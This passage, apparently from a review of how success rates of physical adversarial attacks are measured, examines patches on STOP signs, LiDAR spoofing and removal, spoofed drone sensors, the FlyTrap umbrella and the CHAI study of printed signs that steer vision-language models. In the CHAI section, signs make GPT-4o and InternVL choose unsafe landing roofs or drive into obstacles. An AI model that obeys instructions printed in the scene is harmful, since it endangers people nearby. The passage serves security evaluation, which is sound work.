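The 51.6% may also be too high a starting point. The 89.8% reported for FTE raises it considerably, as the other two attacks average only 32.5%. The team's rebuilt version of FTE reached only 35.7% against the six academic detectors. The rebuilt version may be weaker than the original, although its white-box rate of 98.7% almost equals the published 98.8%, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original, with 84.5% against 60.5%. A copy can still match the original on the model it was designed for and transfer worse to others. The original FTE was designed for Chinese speed-limit signs,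 and the detectors to which it transferred so well were all trained on the same set of Chinese road images.

Differences between the surrogates and the products very probably contributed. The surrogates were trained on public image datasets, and nobody outside the companies knows which data or network designs the products use. The two successes against C2 support this explanation, because each depended on the choice of surrogate.

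Wang and colleagues emphasise the role of spatial memory, but it cannot explain the results for C1, the one model without it. The strict success rule for STOP signs may partly explain those results. An attack had to keep the symbol off C1's display for the whole approach, which is almost as hard as preventing a car with memory from storing the sign.

The low speed also favoured the cars, so the hiding attacks might have succeeded more often at road speed. But a camera at 5 mph records the printed pattern with little motion blur, which may help the attack.

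Map data can be ruled out more confidently, because the signs were on the roof only for the tests and no map could have included them.

It is also unclear why C2 was so easy to fool with these two patterns. Wang and colleagues suggest that its manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the long development cycle of cars leaves them with older neural networks. The first is plausible because a high confidence threshold makes it easier for an attack to hide a sign from the detector. C2 recognised the speed limit under all six patterns, so it may apply different thresholds to different signs. The team informed the manufacturer, which could check this by running its detector on recordings of the two patterns and reading the confidence scores.

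### Laser attacks on different LiDARs

Testers can buy a LiDAR sensor separately and record every point it measures, but they have to pass the points to a research detector instead of the software in a commercial vehicle.

A LiDAR calculates the distance to an object as d = ct/2, where t is the time between a laser pulse and its echo and c is the speed of light. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that the receiver normally cannot distinguish an attacker's light from a real echo. An echo that arrives 10 nanoseconds late makes an object appear 1.5 metres farther away, so an attacker has to time many pulses very precisely to create a false car.

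*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes early LiDAR injection attacks. One team produced false points by relaying a LiDAR's pulses from another place, and a second team controlled where the points appeared, even very close to the victim. Later studies used these techniques to fool object detectors, but they relied on a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016.

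*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New Gen*, a 2024 study led by Takami Sato, measured attacks on nine LiDARs, using three types of object detector trained on five datasets. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers had certain abilities, but these held only for the VLP-16 and not for the other eight sensors. Researchers therefore could not apply a success rate measured on the VLP-16 to LiDARs in general, although they had little other data until then.

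Two protective features explain much of the difference. Some newer sensors randomise the timing of their pulses, so an attacker cannot know when a pulse left, and false points scatter instead of forming a shape. Others give their pulses a recognisable pattern, or fingerprint, and reject echoes without it. Manufacturers introduced both features mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026).

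A LiDAR's generation is only a rough guide to whether it resists the older attacks, however. Guesmi and Shafique compare three first-generation LiDARs with six newer ones, and list random timing for five of the newer sensors and none of the older ones. If these are the same nine sensors as in the 2024 study, as the matching number suggests, then two of the eight that resisted the older attacks were first-generation models without random timing. One of those two fires two laser beams at once and the other fires eight, whereas the VLP-16 fires one. Firing several beams at once may have made it harder to place individual false points.

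Removing real objects worked on a wider range of sensors. The attacker sends pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR does, so that false returns drown out nearly every real echo. Random timing offers less protection against this attack because the attacker does not need to know when each pulse left. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) state in *WIP*, a progress report on removal attacks, that the attack removed more than 72% of the points in a 10-by-10-metre area and also made real vehicles disappear.

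The 72% is a share of points, an even smaller unit than the camera frame, not the chance that a detector misses a car. A detector may still recognise a car from the remaining 28%, or miss it when far fewer points are removed if they all lie on that car. To get an attack success rate, testers have to run the detector on point clouds captured with and without the laser and count the vehicles it misses in each case.

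Work from 2026 mostly confirms the division between injection and removal attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* presents an injection attack that makes a vehicle misjudge its own position. It describes LiDARs with anti-interference features as an effective defence against injection and says that its own attack, which requires knowledge of the sensor's scan pattern, may be of limited use against them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* still ranks the high-frequency removal attack among the most effective. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* reports that adapted versions of this attack work even against sensors with timing fingerprints. Both of these last two papers propose new defences, which creates some incentive to present the existing ones as insufficient.

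These results cover cases where the laser hits the sensor. According to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, the nine-sensor study combined real-world tests with computer modelling. On a road, the attacker must keep the beam on a small moving target, and *WIP* (2024), a progress report on attacks against vehicles at cruising speed, calls aiming from the roadside a significant technical challenge. A success rate for a whole encounter would have to include the runs in which the laser missed and account for the vehicle's cameras, which a laser aimed at the LiDAR leaves largely undisturbed.

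### Small robots as stand-ins for cars

A full-size car is expensive and dangerous to crash, so some researchers use small, much cheaper self-driving platforms. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested two, the JetRacer and the Yahboom X3, and took their main measurements on the Yahboom. A camera films the track, a neural network predicts the point the robot should drive towards, and a simple controller turns this prediction into a steering command.

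Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack ten times and did ten more runs without an attack. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the attack runs had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. They measured how far the steering value, on the software's own scale, deviated from its average in unattacked driving, and how much the number of images processed per second fell. They did not calculate a success rate. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for some of the attacks.

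| Attack | Steering deviation | Fall in images per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 ± 0.125 | none (4% rise) |
| Noise added to the camera images | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 1.2% |
| Images altered in a single step | 0.272 ± 0.113 | 21.1% |
| Images altered in repeated steps | 0.419 ± 0.163 | 68.5% |
| Steering output replaced | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 0.3% |
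| Images dropped | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 74.8% |

All of these attacks except the projected lane lines assume that the attacker already has access to the robot's software or network. Their results show the damage after a break-in and provide little evidence of what a roadside pattern could do.

The repeated alteration of images raised the processing time per image by 3,360%, because the robot's own processor had to calculate the altered images while the robot was driving. A simulator can hide this problem. The robot may have steered badly because the images were false, because it received too few of them, or both. A printed pattern would not slow the processor down, so the 0.419 cannot be carried over to a physical attack. Nguyen and colleagues list sham attacks, which go through the procedure without changing anything, among their controls. Separate results for these could show how much of the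 deviation came from the slowdown, but the results table has only one control row.

Replacing the steering output had the largest average effect and by far the largest spread. It is the only attack in the table whose steering deviation the paper does not mark as statistically significant, although the text calls its effect steady. The paper also reports that the repeated alteration failed to take effect in 3.2% of trials. That percentage is impossible with ten trials, so it must come from a larger set of runs.

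Tests on small robots include parts of driving that recorded images leave out, such as a real camera, real motors and the delay between them. They can show that an attack works in principle under these conditions, as in the work on diverted routes, where a phone screen steered a model car. But these robots drove at 1 to 2 metres per second with one camera, and their software had no tracker, map or second sensor that could overrule a false prediction. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results may not transfer to larger vehicles, and that steering deviation does not measure lane departures or collisions. To get a success rate even for the robot, they would have to define a failure, such as a wheel crossing the edge of the track, and count the runs in which it happened.

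## Measuring attacks on drones

A car's encounter with a sign ends when the car passes it, but a drone that follows a person may never pass that person. A drone also moves in three dimensions, so its distance from an attacked object and its viewing angle can vary in more ways. Testers therefore have to decide when a flight ends and which events count as a successful attack. The drone may drift off its path, lose its target, land in the wrong place, come close enough for somebody to catch it, or crash.

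Some of these events are successes for one attacker and failures for another. A crash is a failure for someone who wants to divert a drone unnoticed, because the operator may then send a replacement, but a success for someone who wants to get rid of a drone that is following them. Making the drone lose its target would help the second attacker little, since the operator can select the target again.

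### How far off course counts

A hovering drone always moves a little, so a test of drift needs a tolerance, the distance beyond which the drone counts as off course. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) published results for a range of tolerances in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their simulated quadrotor had to hover at 10 metres while an attacker used a previously trained neural network to falsify all of its sensor readings. They tested a feed-forward network, which needs the sensor readings and the drone's latest estimate of its own position and motion, and a recurrent network, which needs only the sensor readings.

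The table shows how many of 100 simulated flights with the feed-forward network reached each distance from the hover point along the horizontal Y axis. The paper gives no unit for these distances, but they are presumably in metres, like the height.

| Distance along Y | Network trained on 600 time steps | Network trained on 800 time steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 98% |
| 1 | 91% | 95% |
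| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 4 | 0% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 62% |
| 8 | 0% | 45% |

With the first network, the attack succeeds almost always, usually or never, depending on the tolerance. The 600 steps are the length of the simulated flight used to train the network, not the length of the test. At 0.01 seconds per step, they last 6 seconds. Training on two more seconds of simulated flight raised the success rate at 4 metres from 0% to 73%, so the 0% was due to the first network's limits, not the drone's resistance to the attack.

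The measured success rate depends on direction as well as distance. At a tolerance of 1 metre, the network trained on 600 steps succeeded in 91% of flights along Y, 30% along the other horizontal axis, X, and 11% vertically. A network trained on 400 steps moved the drone 0.2 metres along Y in 2 flights out of 100, but moved it that far along X in all 100. The training rewarded a large error in the drone's estimate of its own state, whatever the direction. A tester who measured only Y would have concluded that the 400-step attack hardly ever works. Measuring the straight-line distance from the hover point avoids this problem.

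Khazraei and colleagues also combine the estimation errors for all twelve quantities that describe the drone's state into one figure. These quantities include speeds and angles as well as positions, so the figure is not a distance in metres.

The tables have no row for unattacked flights, but the results for the weakest feed-forward network, trained on 100 steps, can partly replace it. That network never moved the drone 0.2 metres along Y in 100 flights, so ordinary wobble probably doesn't explain the 99%.

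A tolerance also needs a time limit. In the example flight that Khazraei and colleagues plot, the drone moves farther from the hover point the longer the attack lasts. Watching such a drone for longer would therefore raise the success rate at any tolerance it had not yet reached.

### Drifting without an alarm

Attacks on a drone's position estimate often have to meet a second condition, which is that nobody detects them. The usual detector compares each set of sensor readings with the values that the drone's filter predicted. The difference is called the residual, z. The detector calculates

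g = zᵀS⁻¹z

where S describes how much the residuals normally vary, and raises an alarm if g exceeds a threshold η. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack successful if the estimation error reaches a chosen size α at some moment and the probability of an alarm never rises above a chosen value ε.

They set ε to 1% per time step, so at 100 steps per second an unattacked drone produces about one false alarm every second. "Undetected" here means that alarms are no more frequent than usual. If it meant that no alarm sounded for six seconds, even a normal flight would pass only 0.24% of the time (0.99^600, if alarms are independent). No operator would respond to an alarm every second, so a detector in real use would need a different rule, and the attack's success rate against that rule could differ.

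In their driving simulations, Khazraei and colleagues used a more practical rule, which reports an attack if more than two of the last 20 measurements fail the test. They set the threshold so that 5% of measurements fail in normal driving. If the failures are independent, about 7.5% of 20-measurement windows would trigger a false report.

This type of attack must avoid detection to move the drone. Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, explain that a high residual makes the drone reject the sensor reading as well as raising an alarm. This can limit an attack, as it did with an older method that Khazraei and colleagues tested for comparison. That method calculates the false readings from a simplified linear model of the drone. The model is accurate only near the hover point, so farther away the false readings no longer match the filter's predictions.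 According to their results table, the method succeeded in every flight at a combined error of 0.2, in 62% at 0.5 and in none at 0.7 or above.

Kim and colleagues attacked the PX4 autopilot with REQUIEM, a system that learns to imitate the drone's state estimator from its inputs and outputs, then uses the imitation to train a second network that produces false readings. The attacker must first get into the drone's software to read and replace the messages between the sensors and the estimator. An attacker who transmits counterfeit satellite signals or aims sound at a motion sensor lacks this access, and may fail because the signal never reaches the sensor or the receiver rejects it. Results from software injection don't include those failures.

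REQUIEM mainly reports how far attacks made drones deviate. Kim and colleagues report deviations of tens of metres without an alarm, in simulation and with real quadrotors, and up to 2.5 metres when the drone used SAVIOR, a more advanced detector. The real drone flew around a triangle with two one-metre sides in a laboratory, so the deviations of tens of metres presumably come from the simulator. Because a motion-capture system replaced satellite positioning in the laboratory, these flights did not test how a satellite receiver would respond.

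"Up to 2.5 metres" is a maximum, so it doesn't show how often the attack reached 1 metre. Whether a 2.5-metre deviation matters depends on the mission. PX4 by default accepts satellite data with an estimated horizontal error of just under 3 metres, so a drone surveying a field could be that far off without any attack. On the laboratory triangle, a 2.5-metre deviation puts the drone well outside its route. Distances are still more useful than yes-or-no results if the study publishes one for every flight, because readers can then apply their own tolerance and calculate the success rate.

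### An umbrella that shrinks the target

Success is easier to define for FlyTrap, Xie and colleagues' attack on drones that follow a person, because the attacker wants the drone to come close. The attacker points an umbrella with a printed pattern at the drone, which makes the tracking model put its box around a small part of the pattern. The drone then flies closer to restore the box's size.

A simple camera model predicts where the drone will stop. An object of length s at distance d appears in the image with a length of fs/d, where f is the camera's focal length. At the start, a person of height h at distance d₀ has a box of length fh/d₀. The attack replaces it with a box that is a fraction r of the umbrella's length u. The drone stops when fur/d equals fh/d₀, so

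d = (u/h) × r × d₀

A drone that starts at 12 metres would stop at 3 metres if the umbrella were half as tall as the person and the box were half as long as the umbrella.

The test also needs a control because, according to the formula, an ordinary umbrella of that size could halve the distance if the tracker put its box around the umbrella (r = 1). Xie and colleagues therefore repeated their tests of commercial drones with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted in ten repetitions.

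In the first stage, Xie and colleagues inserted the patterns digitally into aerial videos and tested four tracking models. A frame counted as a success if the model's predicted box met three conditions. It had to be small enough compared with the umbrella, lie entirely within the umbrella, which ensured that the umbrella caused the error, and have a confidence score high enough for the drone to act on it. They calculated the success rate for every combination of nine size thresholds and nine confidence thresholds, then averaged the 81 results.

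For comparison, they tested an umbrella with a photograph of the tracked person, an attack that requires no knowledge of neural networks. The table gives averages over the four models, and a dash marks a combination that the paper does not report.

| Pattern | Same person and place as in the design videos | New person and new place |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the person | 36.0% | 12.6% |
| FlyTrap, basic version | 33.9% | – |
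| FlyTrap, designed for a shrinking distance | 53.6% | 34.0% |

In familiar surroundings, the photograph did slightly better than FlyTrap's basic pattern. That pattern would have looked much more effective if the study had compared FlyTrap only with a blank umbrella.

These averages are hard to convert into flight distances. Xie and colleagues write that an attack which always meets the size thresholds from 0.5 upwards would score 50%, yet would halve the distance to the person. With nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, such an attack would meet five and score 56%. The thresholds also refer to area, while the formula uses length. A box with half the area has sides 71% as long, so a drone that keeps the area constant would cover less of the distance than the paper suggests.

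**A drone carried by hand.** The second stage produced the 100% success rate that the paper's introduction cites for white-box attacks. Xie and colleagues built a drone with a camera, tracking software and flight controller, but for safety reasons they did not fly it in this test. An experimenter carried it towards the umbrella until the tracking box was as large as at the start. They repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, with the same person and place as in the design videos, and counted how often the drone ended within three distances of the person:

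- 9 metres, the range of a net gun
- 6 metres, the range of an existing attack that shines light into a drone's cameras
- 0.5 metres, which they call a crash

All six patterns had a 100% success rate at 9 metres. At 6 metres, five had 100% and one had 85.7% (6 of 7). The two patterns designed for a shrinking distance reached 0.5 metres every time, and the other four never reached it.

The results for 9 metres are weak evidence. If the seven starting points were one metre apart, the drone was already within 9 metres at four of them before anyone opened the umbrella, so a pattern with no effect would have succeeded 57% of the time. The results for 0.5 metres do not have this problem, and they clearly separate the two types of pattern. But a person carrying a drone stops exactly when the box is the right size, while a flying drone has momentum, reacts with a delay and may lose its target on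 the way.

**Commercial drones in flight.** Xie and colleagues then flew three consumer drones, ten times each, without knowing which tracking models they used.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

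This time they left out the thresholds that a drone already met at the start. They also recorded the DJI Mini's controller screen, which showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the pattern as the drone descended and flew forwards, supporting their explanation of why it approached.

The two small drones came within half a metre much more often than the DJI Mini, and Xie and colleagues suspect that the small drones lack a check on the state of the tracker. But they had to cover only about 1.5 metres, compared with 11.5 for the DJI Mini, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the product and how much to the starting distance. A drone can also meet the 0.5-metre threshold without colliding. Some flights did end in a collision, but in the published HoverAir demonstration, the attacker hits the drone with the umbrella once it is within reach.

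An observer estimated each distance by walking beside the drone past markers on the ground and combining the ground distance with the drone's altitude. An error of half a metre would not matter for a drone that stopped at 4 metres, but could change the recorded result for one that stopped near 6 or 9. The person's posture probably mattered too, since Xie and colleagues noticed that the attack worked more often when the umbrella covered the whole body. A repeat of the test would have to keep posture constant.

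Only one umbrella design worked on the commercial drones, so the counts in the table are for the best of several designs. That design belonged to the basic type, which had never come within 0.5 metres in the hand-carried test. Its pattern looks roughly like a standing person, which may be why it works on unfamiliar trackers. The paper reports no commercial flights with the type of pattern that succeeded every time in the hand-carried test, giving as the reason that this type is specific to trackers whose workings the attacker knows.

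The digital test would not have predicted the flight results either. When Xie and colleagues tried the successful design on tracking models other than the one it was made for, its average frame-level score was 18.2%. Success rates for patches on STOP signs usually dropped from the single frame to the whole encounter, but here they rose to 60% and 80% for the two small drones. This is partly because the 18.2% averages over very strict thresholds, and a drone that starts 2 metres away can come dangerously close without the tracker's box becoming tiny. The drones may also use trackers that this pattern fools more easily.

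**Detection.** Xie and colleagues also tested whether software that looks for inconsistencies would detect the attack. One such defence, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with the output of a person detector and a model of human poses. It raised an alarm in 88.8% of cases for the ordinary attack and in 52.4% for a version designed to evade it. But an ordinary umbrella set it off in 66.3% of cases, so the 52.4% is weak evidence of how well VOGUES recognises attacks.

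The study does not report how often an attack both shrank the box and avoided an alarm, so the published figures give only a range for that rate. For the tracking model MixFormer, the evasive version of the attack had a success rate of 69.4% and raised no alarm in 67.6% of cases. If both percentages refer to the same frames, the joint rate lies between 37.0% and 67.6%.

They also asked 200 people which of nine umbrellas looked most suspicious, and ten chose the FlyTrap umbrella. The other 190 may also have found it suspicious, but less so than another umbrella.

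### Signs that a drone reads as instructions

Some experimental drones and cars use a vision-language model, which takes images and a written question and answers in words. Such a model can also read, so a printed sign may influence its answer. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with two models, GPT-4o and InternVL, in three main tasks:

- In the landing task, the model sees two rooftops, one of them crowded, and has to choose the safe one for an emergency landing. The sign is on the crowded roof.
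- In the search task, a system called CloudTrack asks the model whether a car is the police car that the drone is looking for. The attacker labels another car.
- In the driving task, a system called DriveLM asks the model a series of questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action, such as braking or turning left.

An attack on an image counted as successful if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. Burbano and colleagues optimised the wording and colours of each sign on one set of images and then tested the sign on a second set. The table shows the results from the second set.

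| Task | Model | No attack | With sign | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 71.4% | 71.4 |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% | 30.3 |
| Search | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 91.0% | 91.0 |
| Search | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% | 51.5 |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% | 79.8 |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% | 18.2 |

Burbano and colleagues emphasise that the attack works at least half the time in every row. InternVL gave the wrong answer in about half of cases with the sign in the driving task, but it also did so in a third of cases without one, so the sign accounts for only about 18 points. That difference is uncertain, because the paper gives both percentages a margin of about 15 points. GPT-4o hardly ever gave the wrong answer without a sign, so its rates measure the attack's effect almost directly.

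The second set of images matters because a sign can fit one view too closely. When Burbano and colleagues designed a separate sign for each landing image, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 84.4% of the time on those images but only 48.4% on new ones. A drone's exact position is hard to predict, so the lower rate is more realistic.

They did not test a neutral sign, such as an advertisement, but other results partly make up for this missing control. Text on a roof is evidently not enough by itself, since wording taken from an earlier method, with optimised colours, fooled GPT-4o in only 6.3% of the landing images. Their own wording fooled it in 25.5% in simple colours, such as black and white, and the full design did so in 72.8%.

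These tests used images, and no drone flew in any of them. The landing and search images came from a simulator, the driving images came from recordings of real streets, and the signs were added digitally. An attack in the search task counted as a success if the model misidentified a car in a picture, without a drone having to follow that car.

In a simulated flight version of the landing task, the drone always chose the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs when there was one. The paper does not state the number of runs, but there must have been at least 12, since no smaller number gives a percentage that rounds to 92. The rate is higher than the 71 to 73% for GPT-4o on single images, but this does not show that flying makes the attack stronger, because the simulated flight used only one pair of roofs and the hazard was debris instead of people.

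Burbano and colleagues ran one further experiment on a real machine, a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. They describe a successful attack as one that makes the car drive forwards and collide. However, they measured the published rates by taking photographs with the car's camera and counting how often the model's command was to proceed.

| Sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
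| None | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On the robot in front | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| Beside the route | 92.5% | 42.1% |

These rates include the effects of printing, lighting and a real lens, which the digital tests leave out, but not the effects of driving. A moving car would run the model repeatedly as it approached, and a single command to stop or proceed might determine whether it collided. The result would depend on how the car's software combines successive outputs, just as a tracker's rules determine whether a car keeps track of a STOP sign.

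In one published example, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned that the car could hit something if it moved forwards, but recommended proceeding because the sign suggested that it was safe. The model had detected the obstacle, so a test of obstacle detection alone would have recorded no failure.

### No common test for drones

Burbano and colleagues write that they made their own aerial images because no standard datasets exist for drone applications. Xie and colleagues also made their own by filming four people in several outdoor locations. Khazraei and colleagues used a mathematical model of a quadrotor, and Kim and colleagues ran PX4 in a simulator and on laboratory drones. No two of these studies measured the same event on the same drone, so their success rates can't be ranked. Researchers who attack driving software can at least use the CARLA Leaderboard's shared routes and infraction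 counts.

A shared set of aerial videos would help researchers compare tracking models, but it would not have predicted which umbrella worked on the consumer drones. Those thirty flights also produced the only success rates above that were measured on a real drone in flight. A common flight test would need fixed starting distances and time limits, a rule for what the operator may do, and a control object the same size as the attacker's. It would also need a complete record of the drone's position and alarms during each flight. Researchers could then use the same record to count different outcomes, such as flights that came within half a metre or flights that drifted 2 metres without an alarm.

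## How rates change with test conditions and between studies

Success rates vary even when the attack, the target and the definition of success stay the same. A patch that hides a sign at 10 metres in the shade may fail at 20 metres in the sun. A second team that rebuilds a published attack may also measure a very different rate.

### Distance, angle and height

A sign 40 metres from a camera appears a tenth as wide as it does at 4 metres, so the fine details of a printed pattern merge. If a car approaches the sign at constant speed from 45 to 4 metres, most frames show a small sign, because the car spends only about a tenth of that time within 8 metres, where the sign appears at more than half its largest width.

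Distance doesn't always weaken an attack. In the 2024 transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, three hiding attacks succeeded on average in 28.8% of frames within 5 metres and in 53.9% at 20 to 25 metres. The six detectors may have missed some of the distant signs even without an attack, but the team doesn't give their detection rates for unaltered signs.

The viewing angle matters because a flat sign seen from 60° to the side looks half as wide. Many earlier teams filmed while moving straight towards a STOP sign and rotated the sign to simulate different angles. In 2023, Wang and colleagues filmed from the driving lane instead, with the sign at the roadside. Within 30 feet (9 metres) of the sign, their rebuilt version of the RP2 attack succeeded in 61.0% of frames in the original set-up. The recordings from the lane would give about 53% over the same distance, even if the patch had worked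 in every frame closer than 4 metres.

Jia and colleagues also tested sign height. On a sunny day, they filmed their altered signs from straight ahead, with the signs first about 1.5 metres and then about 5.5 metres above the ground.

| Attack | Distance | Sign at 1.5 m | Sign at 5.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing | 0–10 m | 60% | 100% |
| Chosen wrong label | 20–25 m | 54% | 96% |
| Chosen wrong label | 25–30 m | 3% | 57% |

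At other distances, raising the sign weakened the attacks. Within 10 metres, the success rate for the chosen wrong label fell by 45 percentage points, and at 15 to 20 metres, the success rate for the appearing attack fell by 25 points.

The viewing angle can explain the changes near the sign but can hardly explain those far away. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, the higher sign is 39° above the line of sight at 5 metres, but only about 8° at 27 metres. The jump from 3% to 57% probably has another cause, such as a different background or different sunlight on the sign. A team that tested only one distance could have concluded that height helps the attacker or that it hurts, depending on which distance they chose.

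### Light, movement and the camera

Some of the clearest comparisons of success rates under different light and movement conditions come from attacks that hide cars from software that analyses overhead images. These attacks do not affect the flight of any drone carrying the camera. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put printed patches on car roofs and filmed a street from 40 metres up a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

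Each figure in the table is the detector's average objectness score with the patch divided by its average score without it. The objectness score is the detector's estimated probability that a box contains an object, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Car | Street, sun, parked | Street, shade, parked | Street, sun and shade, moving | Car park, sun, parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 25.1% | 25.5% | 34.3% | 50.9% |
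| White | 28.5% | 19.7% | 28.6% | 74.6% |

Bright light can reflect off the printed paper and wash out its colours. The patch on the white car worked better in the shade, but light made almost no difference on the grey car. Reflection may have a stronger effect at night, when a nearby lamp lights the sign directly. In the dark, Jia and colleagues' attempts to make the system give a sign a chosen wrong label almost always failed within 10 metres. They attribute the weaker results at night to reflections that covered the pattern.

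Movement blurs the pattern, because a car at 25 mph travels 11 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. The moving cars passed through both sun and shade, so only the grey car, for which light hardly mattered, allows a fair comparison. Its remaining score rose from about 25% to 34%, so movement weakened the attack a little. The simulations showed that speed also changes the braking distance and the number of frames for a car approaching a sign.

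Location made the largest difference. On the white car in the sun, the remaining score was 28.5% in the street and 74.6% in the car park. The two places also differed in camera, camera height and background, and Du and colleagues designed a separate patch for each, so the difference cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

The camera may well account for some of the variation in success rates. The lens, exposure, compression and resizing all alter a pattern before the detector processes the image. Jia and colleagues filmed with a 64-megapixel phone and a 16-megapixel phone but did not publish separate results for each. Wang and colleagues also used a phone in 2023. The cameras built into cars may record the same patterns differently.

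Du and colleagues write that the attack was much more successful on a third, blue car. Its remaining score in the car park was 20.8%, but it was the only car there in the shade. The team did not test every combination because of the cost, which included approval from the aviation authority, so readers cannot separate the effect of the car from that of the light.

A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the system's threshold, so none of these percentages is a success rate. In two examples from the car park, scores above 0.9 fell to 0.315 and 0.396, but a system with a threshold of 0.25 would still detect the car in both.

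### Weather and printing

Researchers rarely test in real rain or fog, so most evidence about bad weather comes from altered images. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) rebuilt the attack on overhead images and added simulated weather to the test images. The table shows the detector's mean average precision (mAP), an accuracy measure that combines how many cars it finds with how many of its detections are correct.

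| Car roof | No added weather | Simulated weather |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 56.2% | 34.2% |
| Random pattern | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| Designed patch | 6.0% | 7.1% |

Simulated weather alone lowered the detector's accuracy by 22 points. The designed patch reduced accuracy by 50 points in the original images but by only 27 in simulated weather, partly because the weather had already lowered accuracy. Adding weather to images of patched cars raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because fog and rain obscure the pattern as well as the car.

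In Woo and Lee's tests of roof patches without added weather, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 50 points of accuracy lost with the designed pattern. This contradicts their conclusion that most of the loss comes from the design and not from merely covering part of the car. The design matters more for the objectness score, which fell by 29.1% with the random pattern and by 72.6% with the designed one.

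Printing adds its own errors because printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen and paper reflects light. None of these studies measured that effect separately, but Du and colleagues compared digital and printed versions of two layouts, the roof patch and strips on the ground around the car. When they inserted the patterns digitally into pictures of the street, the strips were stronger, reducing the objectness score by 81.4% compared with 71.2% for the roof patch. When they placed printed patterns around or on parked cars in the sun, the roof patch was stronger. On the grey car, 25.1% of the score remained with the roof patch and 42.9% with the strips. On the white car, the figures were 28.5% and 74.8%.

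Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, which testers can control perfectly in a digital test, while a roof patch stays on the car. If so, the reversal comes more from placement than from printing. Either way, a defender relying on a digital test would have prepared for the wrong layout.

### Which conditions to test

A grid divides each condition into levels and tests the combinations, which shows where an attack works and where it fails. Jia and colleagues' grid has 70 combinations of distance, angle and light for each attack, with three kinds of light and night tests only up to 25 metres. Grids grow quickly as conditions are added, and seven conditions with three levels each would need 2,187 combinations.

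To estimate how often an attack would succeed against ordinary traffic, the tester randomly samples times, speeds and weather in the proportions in which they occur on the road. Woo and Lee chose the simulated weather at random, but gave equal probability to seven options: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours and no change. Snow and fog each affected about one image in seven, so the resulting average does not describe any particular city.

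In a search for the worst case, the tester tries many conditions and concentrates on the most harmful, to find out whether the attack works reliably in any of them. The highest rate in such a search is partly luck, so the tester needs to confirm it with new runs. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success in each of 20 conditions, and the tester makes five runs in each. There is a 70% chance that at least one condition shows a success rate of 60% or more.

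An average over a grid does not answer any of these questions by itself. It is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where r₁ to rₖ are the success rates in the k conditions and the weights w₁ to wₖ add up to 1. If a study simply averages its results, every weight is 1/k, and the average depends on how the team happened to divide the grid. In Jia and colleagues' grid, four of the five ranges of angle lie beyond 30°. On a straight road with a sign 3 metres to the side of the camera's path, a car sees the sign at more than 30° only in the last 5 of the 30 metres. An equal average over the grid would therefore give 80% of the weight to angles that occur on about 17% of the road.

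Here is an invented example with two junctions, where the same patch has these success rates:

| Junction | Sun | Cloud | Night | Equal weights | Weighted by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 10% | 47% | 59% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 30% | 50% | 54% |

Half of the traffic passes in sun, 30% under cloud and 20% at night. Junction B looks more dangerous if the three conditions are weighted equally, but junction A does if they are weighted by traffic. An attacker who can choose the junction but not the weather should expect a 59% success rate, while one who puts the patch up only in sunshine can reach 90% at junction A. Tests should therefore use the worst case for whatever the attacker can choose, such as the place and the height of the sign, and realistic proportions for everything else.

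### The same attack rebuilt by another team

Wang and colleagues rebuilt three hiding attacks for their 2024 study of commercial cars because none of the original teams had released its code. They worked from the papers, consulted the original researchers, and tested each attack on the same model and at the same distances as the original paper. The last column repeats the per-frame rates they measured on printed STOP signs.

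| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt, original set-up | STOP sign, 0–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 56.8% |
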